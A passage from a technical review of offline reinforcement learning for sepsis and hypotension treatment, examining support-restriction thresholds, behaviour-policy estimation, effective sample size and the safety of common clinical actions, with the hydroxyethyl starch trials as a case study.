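$$A(x; \mathcal{D}, \delta) = \{a : \text{the record } \mathcal{D} \text{ contains } (x', a) \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le \delta\}.$$

The policy gives zero probability to every action that isn't allowed and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as the support restriction does. The POELA algorithm applies this rule while maximizing a weighted estimate minus a variance penalty.

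Either rule can be stricter than the other. A treatment that one of 40 patients within the radius received is eligible, but its 2.5% share fails a 3% threshold. A treatment that four of the 100 nearest patients received, all four of them outside the radius, passes the threshold but is ineligible. The researchers show one sepsis patient for whom each rule was stricter at some points in the stay.

Their theorem says that the one-step weights of the recorded patients within $\delta$ of any recorded state add up to at least

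$$1 - \delta L |\mathcal{A}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's probabilities can change with distance. The proof is short. Every eligible action was taken by at least one patient in the neighbourhood. That patient's weight is at least the policy's probability of the action in the patient's own state, since the behaviour probability in the denominator can't exceed 1. This probability is within $\delta L$ of the one at the centre, and the probabilities at the centre sum to 1.

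The guarantee is modest. The weights in a neighbourhood of 50 patients would ideally add up to about 50, but the theorem's lower bound on their sum is at most 1. With the 25 actions and radii of 0.4 to 1.0 used in the sepsis experiment, the bound is positive only if $L$ is below 0.1 at the smallest radius and 0.04 at the largest. A neural network need not be that smooth. The theorem also covers only single steps, so the product of the weights over a whole stay can still be close to zero. The rule doesn't cap the weights either, because one nearby case is enough to make a very rare action eligible. POELA instead caps each patient's total weight at 1,000.

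#### Results in a simulator

The first test used a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours, with a monthly choice between a full dose of chemotherapy and none for 30 months. The data came from a policy that followed a nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random. In the original version, the recorded state leaves out some of what determines the tumour's growth, and a second version adds it. Scores run from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy found by training in the simulator, and the overestimate is the estimated score minus the true one. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard errors.

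| Method | True score, original | Overestimate | True score, fuller state | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Probability threshold | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 | 69.2 ± 10.2 | 24.9 |
| Variance penalty only | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 | 63.3 ± 13.3 | 30.8 |
| BCQ | 13.6 ± 0.2 | 80.5 | 82.7 ± 15.2 | 14.8 |
| Q-learning with a joint-frequency filter | 19.6 ± 5.7 | 74.5 | 100.0 ± 0.4 | −2.7 |

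The last two methods assume that the recorded state is sufficient, and they failed when it wasn't. The filter was the best method when the state was sufficient. The eligible-action rule did well in both versions.

The experiment is an unfair comparison of the eligible-action rule and the threshold, because the behaviour policy has only two probabilities, 0.85 and 0.15. A threshold below 0.15 forbids nothing, and a higher one leaves only the nine-month schedule, which scores 68.1, so the threshold method had no useful middle setting. The experiment does illustrate the objection, since the optimiser overestimated its policies even though every action had a probability of at least 15%. The 16-point overestimate has a standard error of 13.6 over five runs, but the 25-point overestimate in the second version is clearer.

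#### Results for sepsis

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* then uses records of 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 dose combinations and up to 20 decisions. The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, so a score is a survival percentage. The researchers estimated the clinicians' probabilities from 100 neighbours and considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation patients. The last column gives the results without that requirement.

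| Method | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective patients, of 2,995 | Without the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 92.3 | 90.9–95.8 | 437 | 528 |
| Probability threshold | 90.2 | 87.2–93.3 | 298 | 21 |
| Variance penalty only | 86.9 | 83.5–89.7 | 289 | 21 |
| BCQ | 25.6 | 7.9–41.9 | 207 | 9 |
| Q-learning with a joint-frequency filter | 27.0 | 13.4–42.5 | 218 | 1.3 |
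| Clinicians | 81.1 | 79.8–82.2 | 2,995 | – |

POELA has the highest estimate, but its interval overlaps with the threshold method's. The gap was similar or smaller with two other models of the clinicians' behaviour. In one variant, where the researchers chose the best policy saved during training, the variance penalty alone scored 85.5 and POELA scored 85.0.

These scores are also circular evidence, because they come from the kind of estimate that the paper shows can mislead even on held-out patients, and no simulator can provide the true values. Taken literally, POELA's score means that different doses of fluids and vasopressors would cut deaths from 19% to 8%, which is hard to believe.

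The weights in the training data give a reason for doubt. Patients who died carried 2.8% of the total weight under POELA's policy, compared with 0.1% under the threshold method's and 0.3% with the variance penalty alone. POELA avoids these patients less, as intended. But about 19% of patients died under the clinicians, judging by the test score, so all three methods gave deaths much less weight than their share of patients. (An appendix puts that share at over 60%, which doesn't fit the test score.) A very good policy would also reduce the weight on deaths, because it would avoid the treatments that caused them, so the weights alone can't show whether a policy would save these patients or only excludes them from the estimate.

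The radius involves the same trade-off as the threshold. As the researchers widened it from 0.4 to 1.0, the estimate on the training patients rose from 91.6 to 99.1, while the effective sample size on the test patients fell from 1,278 to 543. The test estimate peaked at 91.5 with a radius of 0.8.

Without a required minimum effective sample size, the policy chosen with the probability threshold had an effective sample size of only 21, from 2,995 test patients. Its estimated value and effective sample size were identical to those of the policy chosen with the variance penalty alone, probably because the selection had settled on the lowest available threshold, 1%. With 100 neighbours, a 1% threshold forbids only actions that no neighbour received, and every method in the comparison already excluded those. A designer who picks the threshold by estimated value will tend to pick one too loose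 to control the variance, so a minimum effective sample size is also needed.

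## Estimating the behaviour policy and setting the threshold

Researchers have to estimate the probability that doctors will, for example, start a vasopressor in the next hour, because hospitals don't record it. The support restriction therefore forbids treatments whose estimated probability is low, and these may not be the ones doctors rarely choose. The same estimates form the denominators of the importance weights, so a poor model of the doctors' choices can distort both which treatments the policy may choose and how well it seems to perform.

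### From records to probabilities

The simplest estimator counts what clinicians did for similar patients. In POPCORN, Futoma and colleagues take each hour of a patient's stay, find the 100 most similar hours in the record and count how often clinicians chose each action. Suppose they gave nothing in 85 of those hours, a low vasopressor dose in nine, a small fluid bolus in four and both treatments together in two. The estimated probabilities are 85%, 9%, 4% and 2%, so a 3% threshold forbids only the combination.

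The result depends on what counts as similar. POPCORN uses the distance

$$d(o,o') = \sum_i w_i\,(o_i - o'_i)^2,$$

where $o_i$ is one patient's value for measurement $i$, $o'_i$ is the other patient's, and $w_i$ is a weight. The researchers set the weights by hand with an intensive-care doctor. Blood pressure, urine output and the Glasgow coma score (a measure of consciousness) have a weight of 5, lactate 4 and platelets 1. If all measurements are on a common scale, a one-unit difference in blood pressure adds 5 to the distance, and a two-unit difference in platelets adds only 4. Recent treatment also has a weight of 5, so the nearest hours tend to come from patients who were already on the same drugs.

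Missing measurements make the distances less reliable. In SODA-RL, Futoma and colleagues carry the last value forward, or use the population median if there is no earlier value. Clinicians measured lactate in only 5.2% of hours, and in about 22% of hours they had not yet measured it. The state includes markers for missing values, but two patients can still look alike because nobody has taken the measurement that would distinguish them.

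A second approach divides all patients into clusters and counts actions within each one. Lee and colleagues turned each day or so of a hospital stay into 243 features, compressed these with a neural network and grouped the results into 60 clusters. The behaviour policy is the share of days in each cluster on which clinicians gave a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete fluid. Clusters held an average of 3,769 days of development data, so a 3% share would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for an estimate from 100 neighbours. But every patient in a cluster gets the same estimate, including those at its edge.

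Small clusters often contain no cases of some treatments, which can put a zero in the denominator of a weight and leave it undefined. Researchers can *smooth* the counts by adding a small number to each, but the filter may then allow treatments that the data don't support. With 20 actions and one added to each count, a treatment that nobody gave in 12 recorded hours has an estimated probability of $1/32$, or 3.1%, and passes a 3% threshold. It's safer to apply the threshold to the raw counts and use the smoothed ones only in the weights.

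The third option is a classifier, which learns to predict the probability of each action from the state. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of the measurements. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into small groups with yes-or-no questions and uses the share of each treatment in a group as its probability. A neural network is trained to give high probability to the actions that clinicians took. Classifiers don't need a hand-built distance, and they can use evidence from the whole record. But their probabilities for rare treatments may depend mostly on the form of the fitted model when the data contain few or no similar cases.

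### How often the count misjudges a treatment

Even with perfectly matched neighbours, 100 cases are too few to measure a probability of 3% well. If clinicians give a treatment with true probability $p$, and the 100 decisions are independent, the chance that the treatment passes the rule is

$$P(\text{permitted}) = \sum_{k=3}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

The last column gives the corresponding figures for 1,000 neighbours.

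| True probability | Permitted if at least 3 of 100 | Permitted if at least 30 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | almost never |
| 1% | 8% | almost never |
| 2% | 32% | 2% |
| 3% | 58% | 53% |
| 5% | 88% | 99.9% |

A treatment exactly at the threshold is therefore excluded about 42% of the time, and one that clinicians give only 1% of the time passes about 8% of the time. If a patient has 14 such treatments available, about one of them will pass on average. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimated value may well choose that one, with about three cases as evidence.

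Using more neighbours reduces the noise in the estimate, but the added ones are less similar to the patient. If clinicians gave a treatment to 5% of the closest 100 cases and 1% of the next 900, the estimate from all 1,000 is 1.4%, so the rule forbids a treatment that is fairly common for patients like this one.

The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent, which is optimistic because neighbouring hours can come from the same stay. Suppose the 100 hours come from 25 patients, each of whom got the same treatment for four hours. A treatment then passes the threshold if just one patient got it, so a treatment with a true probability of 1% passes 22% of the time.

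A designer who mainly wants to keep rare treatments out can require more cases. A threshold of seven cases in 100 would admit a treatment with a true probability of 3% only about 3% of the time. Its major drawback is that it would also exclude one with a true probability of 5% about 77% of the time.

### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among cases where it assigns a treatment a probability of 3%, clinicians gave that treatment about 3% of the time. A model that accurately predicts the most common action may still assign poor probabilities to rare ones.

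Suppose clinicians withhold treatment from a certain kind of patient 85% of the time, give a low vasopressor dose 6% of the time and a small bolus 4% of the time, and divide the other 5% among 17 treatments. Compare three models:

- A calibrated model reproduces these numbers, and a 3% threshold permits three actions.
- An overconfident model puts 99% on no treatment, so the threshold permits nothing else.
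- An underconfident model puts 40% on no treatment and divides the rest equally. Each other action gets 3.2%, so the threshold permits all 20.

All three models predict "no treatment" and are right 85% of the time.

The probabilities also have to be right for each kind of patient, not just calibrated on average. A model that gives every patient the overall treatment frequencies is calibrated across the whole record, but it can't identify the states in which a generally rare dose is common.

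Errors in the weights also multiply over time. Suppose two patients' recorded actions each had a true probability of 0.5 in every hour, but a model estimates 0.4 for one patient and 0.6 for the other. After ten hours the first patient counts $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times as much as the second, when they should count equally.

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the estimated behaviour policy affect value estimates in a simulated navigation task with five actions and 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the probability of the recorded action could change the estimated value by more than 50%.

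They then compared models on sepsis records with 25 dose combinations. They used the treatments given in the 150 nearest patient states in held-out data as a stand-in for the true probabilities. The scores below are total variation distances from that benchmark, so lower is better. Severity is the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure.

| Model | Severity 0–4 | Severity 5–9 | Severity 10–13 | Severity 14–23 |
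|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The neural network did worst on the sickest patients, for whom there was the least data. But this comparison favours nearest neighbours, because the benchmark is a nearest-neighbour estimate. The comparison is also noisy, because 150 cases can't reproduce the true treatment shares exactly. If all 25 treatments were equally common, a perfect model would score about 0.16 from this sampling error alone.

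A second test by Raghu and colleagues is more convincing because it uses real outcomes. They divided the patients into two groups, estimated the value of the first group's treatment policy from the second group's records, and compared the estimate with the first group's actual returns. The mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbours and 4.04 for the neural network when the groups were random, and 2.04 and 4.65 when the groups differed in vasopressor use. Nearest neighbours' advantage disappeared when the estimator also used a fitted value function, because that function's errors then dominated. Both hypotension papers cite this work for their choice of nearest neighbours.

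Researchers can also correct the weights directly, as *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for weights that compare how often two policies reach each state and action. Calibration cut the mean error in estimated policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole. Both are simulations, where researchers can find out the true values. Correcting the weights does not change which actions are permitted.

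### Effective sample size is a poor test of the model

The effective sample size depends on the model of the clinicians' behaviour as well as on the policy being evaluated. If a policy has an effective sample size of 60 under one model and 5 under another, a researcher using SODA-RL's minimum of 50 would keep the policy under the first model and discard it under the second.

These numbers don't show that the first model is better, because a model can raise the effective sample size by missing real differences between patients. Suppose 100 patients received a treatment that the learned policy would give half the time. Clinicians had a 50% chance of giving it to each of 90 patients and a 5% chance of giving it to each of the other ten. The correct weights are 1 and 10, and the effective sample size is 33. A model that assigns all 100 patients the same probability produces equal weights and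 an effective sample size of 100.

If a researcher scores the estimated behaviour policy against itself, every importance ratio is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 500 out of 500 in this case and warns that this result doesn't validate the fitted model.

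Lee and colleagues seem to have overlooked this. They estimated mortality under their behaviour policy at 6.2%, found the same rate among the 2019 test patients, and took the match as a sign that their states captured clinicians' behaviour. But they report an effective sample size of 6,805 for that policy, which is the entire test set, so every patient must have had the same weight. The estimate was therefore the observed death rate, and it would have matched however badly the model described the clinicians. Their other check could have failed. It found that the model assigned diuretics more often to older patients and to those with signs of fluid overload.

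In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Dutta, Liu and Tang argue more generally that researchers read too much into effective sample size when they treat it as evidence that an estimate is reliable, and they recommend moving towards confidence intervals. An interval that holds the behaviour model fixed would still not account for errors in that model, so a researcher should also compare predicted and actual treatment frequencies in held-out patients, separately for mild and severe cases.

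The best model for the weights may not be the best one for the filter. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the evaluation data often gave more accurate values than the true probabilities did. Suppose clinicians give a treatment half the time, but 60 of 100 recorded patients happened to get it, and 48 of the 60 survived. To score a policy that treats everyone:

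- The true probability gives each treated patient a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate is $2 \times 48/100 = 96\%$.
- The recorded share gives each a weight of $1/0.6$, and the estimate is $48/60 = 80\%$.

Using the recorded share of treated patients in the weights corrects for a chance surplus of these patients, but using it in the filter introduces an error. If clinicians choose a treatment 1% of the time and three of 100 patients happened to receive it, a probability of 3% works well in the weights but overstates how accepted the treatment is.

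### How states, doses and time steps change what looks rare

How rare an action appears depends on which patients the state groups together. Suppose 700 stable patients never got a high vasopressor dose, and 20% of 300 collapsing patients did. If the state doesn't separate the two groups, the estimated probability is 6% for everyone, and a 3% threshold permits the high dose for stable patients. With other proportions, the threshold can forbid a dose that some patients commonly receive.

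The action grid matters just as much. If clinicians give a drug 8% of the time, a single category for all doses passes a 3% threshold, but if it is split into four equally common dose categories, each has 2% and fails. Combining treatments into one action has a similar effect. If 20% of patients get a medium bolus and, independently, 10% get a high vasopressor dose, only 2% get both, so the rule forbids the combination even though each part alone would pass.

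A coarse grid can hide unusual doses. The highest vasopressor category in POPCORN runs from 40 to 150 micrograms per kilogram per hour. If nearly all the recorded doses in that category were close to 40, the rule would still permit the whole category, including doses near 150 that clinicians rarely gave. Lee and colleagues have only two actions, diuretic or no diuretic, so a 3% threshold would rarely forbid anything. In the two clusters where their policy differed from the majority choice, clinicians had still taken the recommended action 34% and 35% of the time.

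Shorter time steps make starting a treatment look rarer. Suppose doctors start a vasopressor in 2% of the hours when a patient isn't yet on one. Over a day, about 38% of untreated patients will begin treatment. With hourly decisions, a 3% threshold forbids the policy from ever starting the drug, although it may continue the drug once a patient is on it. With four-hour decisions, the probability of starting is nearly 8%, so the same threshold allows it. Both hypotension studies could have this problem, since they use hourly steps and match patients partly on recent treatment.

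A threshold therefore can't be carried over from one study to another without its states, actions and time steps.

### Ways to choose the threshold

One way to choose is to decide how many cases a treatment needs and divide by the sample size. Liu and colleagues suggest this for their filter on the joint frequency of state and action, with the cut-off

$$b = \frac{n_0}{n},$$

where $n_0$ is the required number of cases and $n$ the number of recorded steps. Their CartPole record had 10,000 steps, so the three cut-offs they tried (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.005) correspond to 1, 10 and 50 cases. The best cut-off was higher when the policy that collected the data had explored less.

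To turn a required number of cases into a threshold on an action's probability within a state, the designer divides it by the number of times the state occurs. Requiring 20 cases gives a threshold of 4% in a state with 500 recorded hours and 0.2% in one with 10,000. With 100 neighbours, the threshold is 20%, which would forbid most active treatments for most patients. A designer who wants both a reasonable number of cases and a low threshold needs more neighbours than the hypotension studies used.

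For continuous data, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by percentile instead, such as the 2% they used for Hopper. This fixes how much of the logged data to discard, but it doesn't ensure that the rest is well covered. If the data are sparse, the remaining 98% may also be poorly covered.

A researcher can also run the whole analysis at several thresholds and report all the results. Futoma and colleagues tried 1%, 3% and 5% in SODA-RL, but SODA-RL and POPCORN both report results only for 3%. Readers therefore can't tell whether either study's conclusions would hold at a slightly different threshold.

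A small change in the threshold can rule out most actions. In the sepsis simulator that Futoma and colleagues used to test POPCORN, the behaviour policy took its preferred action 86% of the time and each of the seven others 2% of the time. If they had applied the support restriction there with the true probabilities, a 2% threshold would have allowed every action and a 3% threshold only the preferred one.

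### Signs of a bad threshold

If the threshold is too high, most states have one permitted action, and the policy mainly repeats the most common treatment. Its estimated value will tend to stay close to what that treatment achieves, whatever rewards the researcher specifies. A quick check is to calculate the share of recorded states with at least two permitted actions. For their filter, Liu and colleagues also propose checking how often the finished policy's chosen action meets the threshold in the recorded states. If it rarely does, the filter has removed too much, and they advise lowering the threshold and retraining.

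A policy restricted to supported actions always passes the filter used to restrict it, so checking its support requires a second estimate of the clinicians' probabilities, made from other patients. If a treatment with a true probability of 1% passed the first filter by chance, it would fail a new test requiring at least 3 uses in 100 cases about 92% of the time.

*ClinSDT* (2026), a system for sepsis treatment, reports that about 4.8% of its actions fell outside the range of the logged ones. (The rates for its three patient groups are 4.87%, 4.93% and 5.17%, so the overall rate should be about 4.9%.) It also found that the policy's actions were as varied overall as the clinicians'. This comparison is weak evidence, because a policy could match the clinicians' overall mix of doses and still give the high ones to the wrong patients.

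If the threshold is too low, the estimated value rises well above the clinicians' while the effective sample size falls. The estimate may also drop sharply on new patients, and the preferred treatments may change when the researcher splits the data differently. A high estimate with a small effective sample size should count against a threshold, but a search for the highest estimated value will favour such thresholds.

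Suppose a researcher compares a 5% threshold with a looser 1% threshold and picks the one whose policy has the higher estimated survival rate. The estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point at the 5% threshold and 8 points at the 1% threshold. If the errors are independent and the two policies are equally good, the researcher picks the 1% threshold half the time, and in those cases its estimate is about 6 points too high on average. Even if its policy is 4 points worse, the researcher still picks it 31% of the time. Estimates from the same patients are usually correlated, so the exact numbers will differ, but picking the higher estimate still favours noisy estimates.

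Lee and colleagues guarded against this in several ways. They split the development data at random ten times and chose settings, including the strength of their BCQ constraint and the definition of the clusters, by combined performance across the ten validation sets. They also required a minimum effective sample size. They then retrained the policy on all the development data and tested it on patients from a later year.

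They also had the policy defer to clinicians wherever the choice of treatment seemed to matter little. Without deferral, no candidate policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation set, although the BCQ constraint was still available. With deferral but only one data split and one set of clusters, the worst result was an estimated loss of 2.48 points, on a scale where survival scores 100 and death −100. The full procedure gave an estimated gain of 1.03 points.

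Even after choosing the threshold carefully, researchers must still decide which estimate of value to trust. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The apparent performance of learned policies varied significantly with the evaluation measure and the setup of the decision problem, and in some experiments random treatment scored higher than reinforcement learning.

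## Whether common actions are safe actions

A policy can pass every check on thresholds and sample sizes and still harm patients, because the support restriction permits actions based only on how often clinicians chose them. Swapping the labels for survival and death throughout the record would not change which actions are permitted. The restriction is therefore only a soft safety constraint, even though it strictly limits what the policy can do.

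In SODA-RL, Futoma and colleagues describe options drawn from clinicians' practice as likely to be safe, "or at least as safe as current practice". The second claim doesn't follow, because the rule lets a policy give every patient in a group of similar patients a treatment that clinicians gave to only 3% of them. If the treatment kills one in ten of those who receive it, it kills 3 in every 1,000 of these patients under the clinicians and 100 under the policy.

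For a single decision, one weak limit does follow. Let $h(a)$ be the chance that action $a$ harms this kind of patient, and $H_b$ the share whom clinicians harm at present. Any permitted action makes up at least $\tau$ of what clinicians do, so

$$H_b \ge \pi_b(a \mid s)\,h(a) \ge \tau\,h(a), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad h(a) \le \frac{H_b}{\tau}.$$

If clinicians harm 1% of these patients, a permitted action can harm up to 33% of them at a threshold of 3%. If clinicians harm 3% or more, the limit is 100%, so it is no use in intensive care, where death rates are usually well above 3%.

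### The argument from clinicians' habits

The case for calling the rule a safety measure rests on clinicians' judgement, and Futoma and colleagues add that doctors treat conservatively to avoid causing injury. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Clinicians mostly choose reasonable treatments.
2. If they rarely choose a treatment, either they have a reason to avoid it or its effects are unknown.
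3. The recorded state contains what the clinicians acted on.
4. A course of treatment made up of acceptable steps is itself acceptable.

### A common treatment that turned out to be harmful

For years, doctors heavily used hydroxyethyl starch, a *colloid*, which is a fluid whose large molecules are meant to keep it in the bloodstream. The alternative is a *crystalloid*, which is essentially salt water. *Fluid therapy and outcome* followed 4,545 patients in 65 German intensive care units in 2010 and 2011. Colloids went to 54.6% of them, and starch was the most common colloid, at 57%. Roughly three in ten patients therefore received starch, a share far above any threshold in the hypotension studies.

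Perner, Haase and colleagues (2012), in *Hydroxyethyl Starch 130/0.4 versus Ringer's Acetate in Severe Sepsis*, then ran a blinded trial known as 6S. They randomly assigned 804 patients with severe sepsis to starch or to Ringer's acetate, a crystalloid, and analysed 798. After 90 days the results were:

| Outcome | Starch | Ringer's acetate | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 51% | 43% | 1.17 (1.01–1.36) |
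| Treatment with an artificial kidney | 22% | 16% | 1.35 (1.01–1.80) |
| Severe bleeding | 10% | 6% | 1.52 (0.94–2.48) |

The exact difference in death rates is 7.5 percentage points. If it applied to all such patients, giving starch to three in ten would cause about two extra deaths per 100 patients. A policy that gave starch to everyone would cause seven or eight, and the support restriction would allow it.

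The 6S trial has critics, and its confidence interval for deaths only just excludes no effect. A letter defending the trial, *Debate on HES safety is important, but must be based on facts*, confirms that 49% of the patients had received colloids in the day before they entered it, so the trial did not compare starch with no colloid at all. *A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products* concludes that 6S does not settle whether starch damages the kidneys. The European Commission still confirmed the suspension of starch infusions from the market in May 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion recommended for suspension from the market* (2022), although member states could delay the suspension by up to 18 months.

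One harmful fluid doesn't refute the premise that common actions are mostly safe, and clinicians would have given starch with or without an algorithm. A better defence is that the rule only restricts the policy to actions whose effects we can estimate from the record, which is less than ensuring safety. Futoma and colleagues come close to this when they write that the safety step "simply ensures" that the policy avoids actions nobody could evaluate. On this view, heavy use of starch was an advantage because it left thousands of outcomes for a learner to study.

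The records that researchers did study gave conflicting results. In the German units, patients who received colloids had a 67% higher death rate after adjustment for their condition on admission. Further adjustment for vasopressor use, severity of disease and transfusions reduced the difference to zero. Sicker patients received more colloids, which is a reason to trust the further adjustment. But if a fluid leads to more vasopressors and transfusions, adjusting for them hides part of its harm. *Resuscitation with low volume hydroxyethylstarch 130 kDa/0.4* (Boussekey, Darmon and colleagues, 2010) had compared 168 patients who received starch with 195 who did not, and found no association between starch and kidney injury.

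A learner could easily have avoided starch because colloids looked bad in the unadjusted figures. It would have been right by luck, since the same kind of confounding also makes vasopressors look harmful.

Even without confounding, a treatment that barely meets the threshold provides little data for checking its effects. If clinicians chose 30 of 1,000 similar patients at random and gave them starch, a difference in deaths as large as the one in 6S would reach statistical significance only about 13% of the time. So "where effects can be checked" also overstates what a 3% threshold ensures, at least for harms of this size.

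The starch problem didn't arise directly in the hypotension studies. But the fluid action in SODA-RL combines saline, lactated Ringer's solution and three blood products, so a saline bolus and a platelet transfusion of similar volume are the same action, and the rule can't permit one and forbid the other.

### Why a treatment is rare

Doctors may avoid a treatment because it's dangerous, but habit, price and training also affect what they give. Hammond, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Patterns of intravenous fluid resuscitation use in adult intensive care patients*, surveyed 426 intensive care units in 27 countries on single days in 2014. Depending on the region, doctors used colloids in 6.3% to 60.5% of the episodes in which they gave fluid to restore circulation. These differences remained after adjustment for the patients' characteristics. A fluid can therefore be close to the threshold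 for allowed actions in one region's records and standard treatment in another's, so its effects may seem unknown to someone who has only the first region's records.

By 2014, starch had become rare, with doctors giving it in 51 of 2,716 episodes (1.9%). A 3% threshold would forbid starch under those figures but permit it under the German figures from a few years earlier. The mix of countries explains some of the difference, since half of the units in the 2014 survey were Brazilian. But in 84 units that took part in both 2007 and 2014, colloid use fell by half, from 62.0% to 30.9% of episodes, mainly because doctors gave less starch.

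Here rarity did reflect a good reason, as the premise requires, but the reason came from trials and appeared in the records only after doctors had changed their habits. The hypotension data come from MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012, and Perner and colleagues published their results in 2012. A policy learned from these data reflects what doctors believed before then. The rule will keep permitting a discredited treatment unless the designer removes it by hand.

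Forbidding rare actions is still defensible when a designer has only the logged data, because the designer can't tell from the data why those actions are rare. If the rule forbids a treatment that would have helped, patients miss that benefit, but they aren't exposed to an untested treatment.

### Patients who look alike only in the record

With hidden confounding, an action can be common among patients with the same recorded state even though doctors would never choose it for some of them. Suppose 100 patients have the same blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. Twenty of them have fluid in their lungs, which doctors can hear through a stethoscope but the data don't record. Doctors give a fluid bolus to 60 of the other 80 patients and to none of these 20.

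| | Survival with a bolus | Survival without |
|---|---|---|
| 80 patients with clear lungs | 90% | 80% |
| 20 patients with fluid in the lungs | 40% | 70% |

Under the doctors' decisions, 84 of the 100 patients survive. In the record, 90% of those who received a bolus survived, compared with 75% of those who did not, so a learner recommends a bolus for everyone. The rule allows this because the estimated probability of a bolus is 60%. The predicted survival rate is 90%, but the true rate is 80%, lower than the 84% under the doctors. The effective sample size is 60 out of 100, so that check does not flag the problem either. A larger record of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

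The true behaviour probability was zero for the patients with fluid in their lungs, so the rule would have protected them if the state had distinguished them from other patients.

Futoma and colleagues try to recover some of what the doctors knew. The state in SODA-RL records whether staff recently took a measurement, since the decision to order a test can itself be informative. In POPCORN, they regard a patient's current physiology as insufficient for good decisions and infer a hidden state from the patient's history. These methods help when the data contain some sign of the doctor's concern, but they can't help with an observation that nobody entered.

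A more convincing reply is that SODA-RL is meant to show several options to a doctor, who can hear the fluid and reject the bolus. Most of the safety then comes from the doctor, and it would weaken if busy staff began accepting recommendations by default.

### Ten acceptable steps in a row

The rule checks one decision at a time. Suppose that in each of ten successive hours, 20% of doctors would give a one-litre bolus, whatever happened before. Each bolus easily passes a 3% threshold. The chance that a patient receives all ten is

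$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. In a record of 10,000 patients, almost certainly nobody did. A policy that recommends a bolus every hour therefore puts ten litres into a patient by a route that no patient in the record followed, without ever recommending an unusual action.

An unseen sequence of actions isn't necessarily dangerous. If the state contains everything that affects what happens next, a learner can work out the effect of a new sequence from the effects of its steps. Combining familiar steps in new ways is also one of the main ways a policy can improve on the doctors. Doctors also keep track of the running total, and the state in SODA-RL includes the total amount of each treatment so far and in the last eight hours. The rule should therefore compare a patient who has had nine litres with others who have had about as much. If doctors stop giving fluid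 at that point, the tenth litre will be rare and the rule will forbid it.

This is a good reply, but it works only if the data include such patients. A search for the 100 nearest neighbours always returns 100, however different they are. In the example, only 80 of the 10,000 patients have had three boluses in a row after three hours, and only 16 have had four in a row after four hours. By the fourth decision, the 100 neighbours must include patients who have had less fluid, and their doctors' decisions to give another litre count as support for giving it to this patient. Real doctors tend to repeat a treatment once they have started it, so the number of matching patients would probably fall more slowly in real data. A maximum distance between patients, like the one in the eligible-action rule, would address the problem more directly.

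### Limits on harm itself

A designer can also define harm explicitly and limit it. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for sepsis with a method called OGSRL, which sets minimums for oxygen saturation and urine output. Oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, should be at least 92%. Urine output should be at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, since low output is an early sign of kidney injury.

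A separate "guardian" discourages the policy from visiting state-action combinations that the data represent poorly. In the experiments, the guardian estimates how densely the recorded cases cluster around each combination and sets a density cut-off that excludes a chosen share of them. Like the joint-frequency filter, it can reject a common action in a rare state.

The full problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_j}^{\pi} \le \bar{c}_j \;\text{ for each floor } j, \qquad V_g^{\pi} \le \bar{c}_g.$$

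Here $V_r^\pi$ is the expected total reward, and $V_{c_j}^\pi$ is the expected total cost of falling below floor $j$. The guardian's cost $g$ is 1 for each poorly represented combination and 0 otherwise, and $V_g^\pi$ is its expected total. The designer chooses the limits $\bar{c}_j$ and $\bar{c}_g$.

Each limit applies to an average over patients, so individual patients can still spend a long time below a floor. Suppose a stay has 20 four-hour windows, and the limit is an average of two windows below the floor per patient. A policy meets this limit if every patient spends two windows below the floor, but also if one patient in ten spends the whole stay there and the others never do.

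Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets the limits stays within the data for a set number of steps. They also prove a result about safety, but its definition of a safe policy, as printed, would include one that exceeds a limit by a wide margin. This is presumably a misprint. The proofs about staying within the data concern a boundary described by a polynomial, but the experiments use the density estimate instead, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the policies they tested.

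#### What each part contributed

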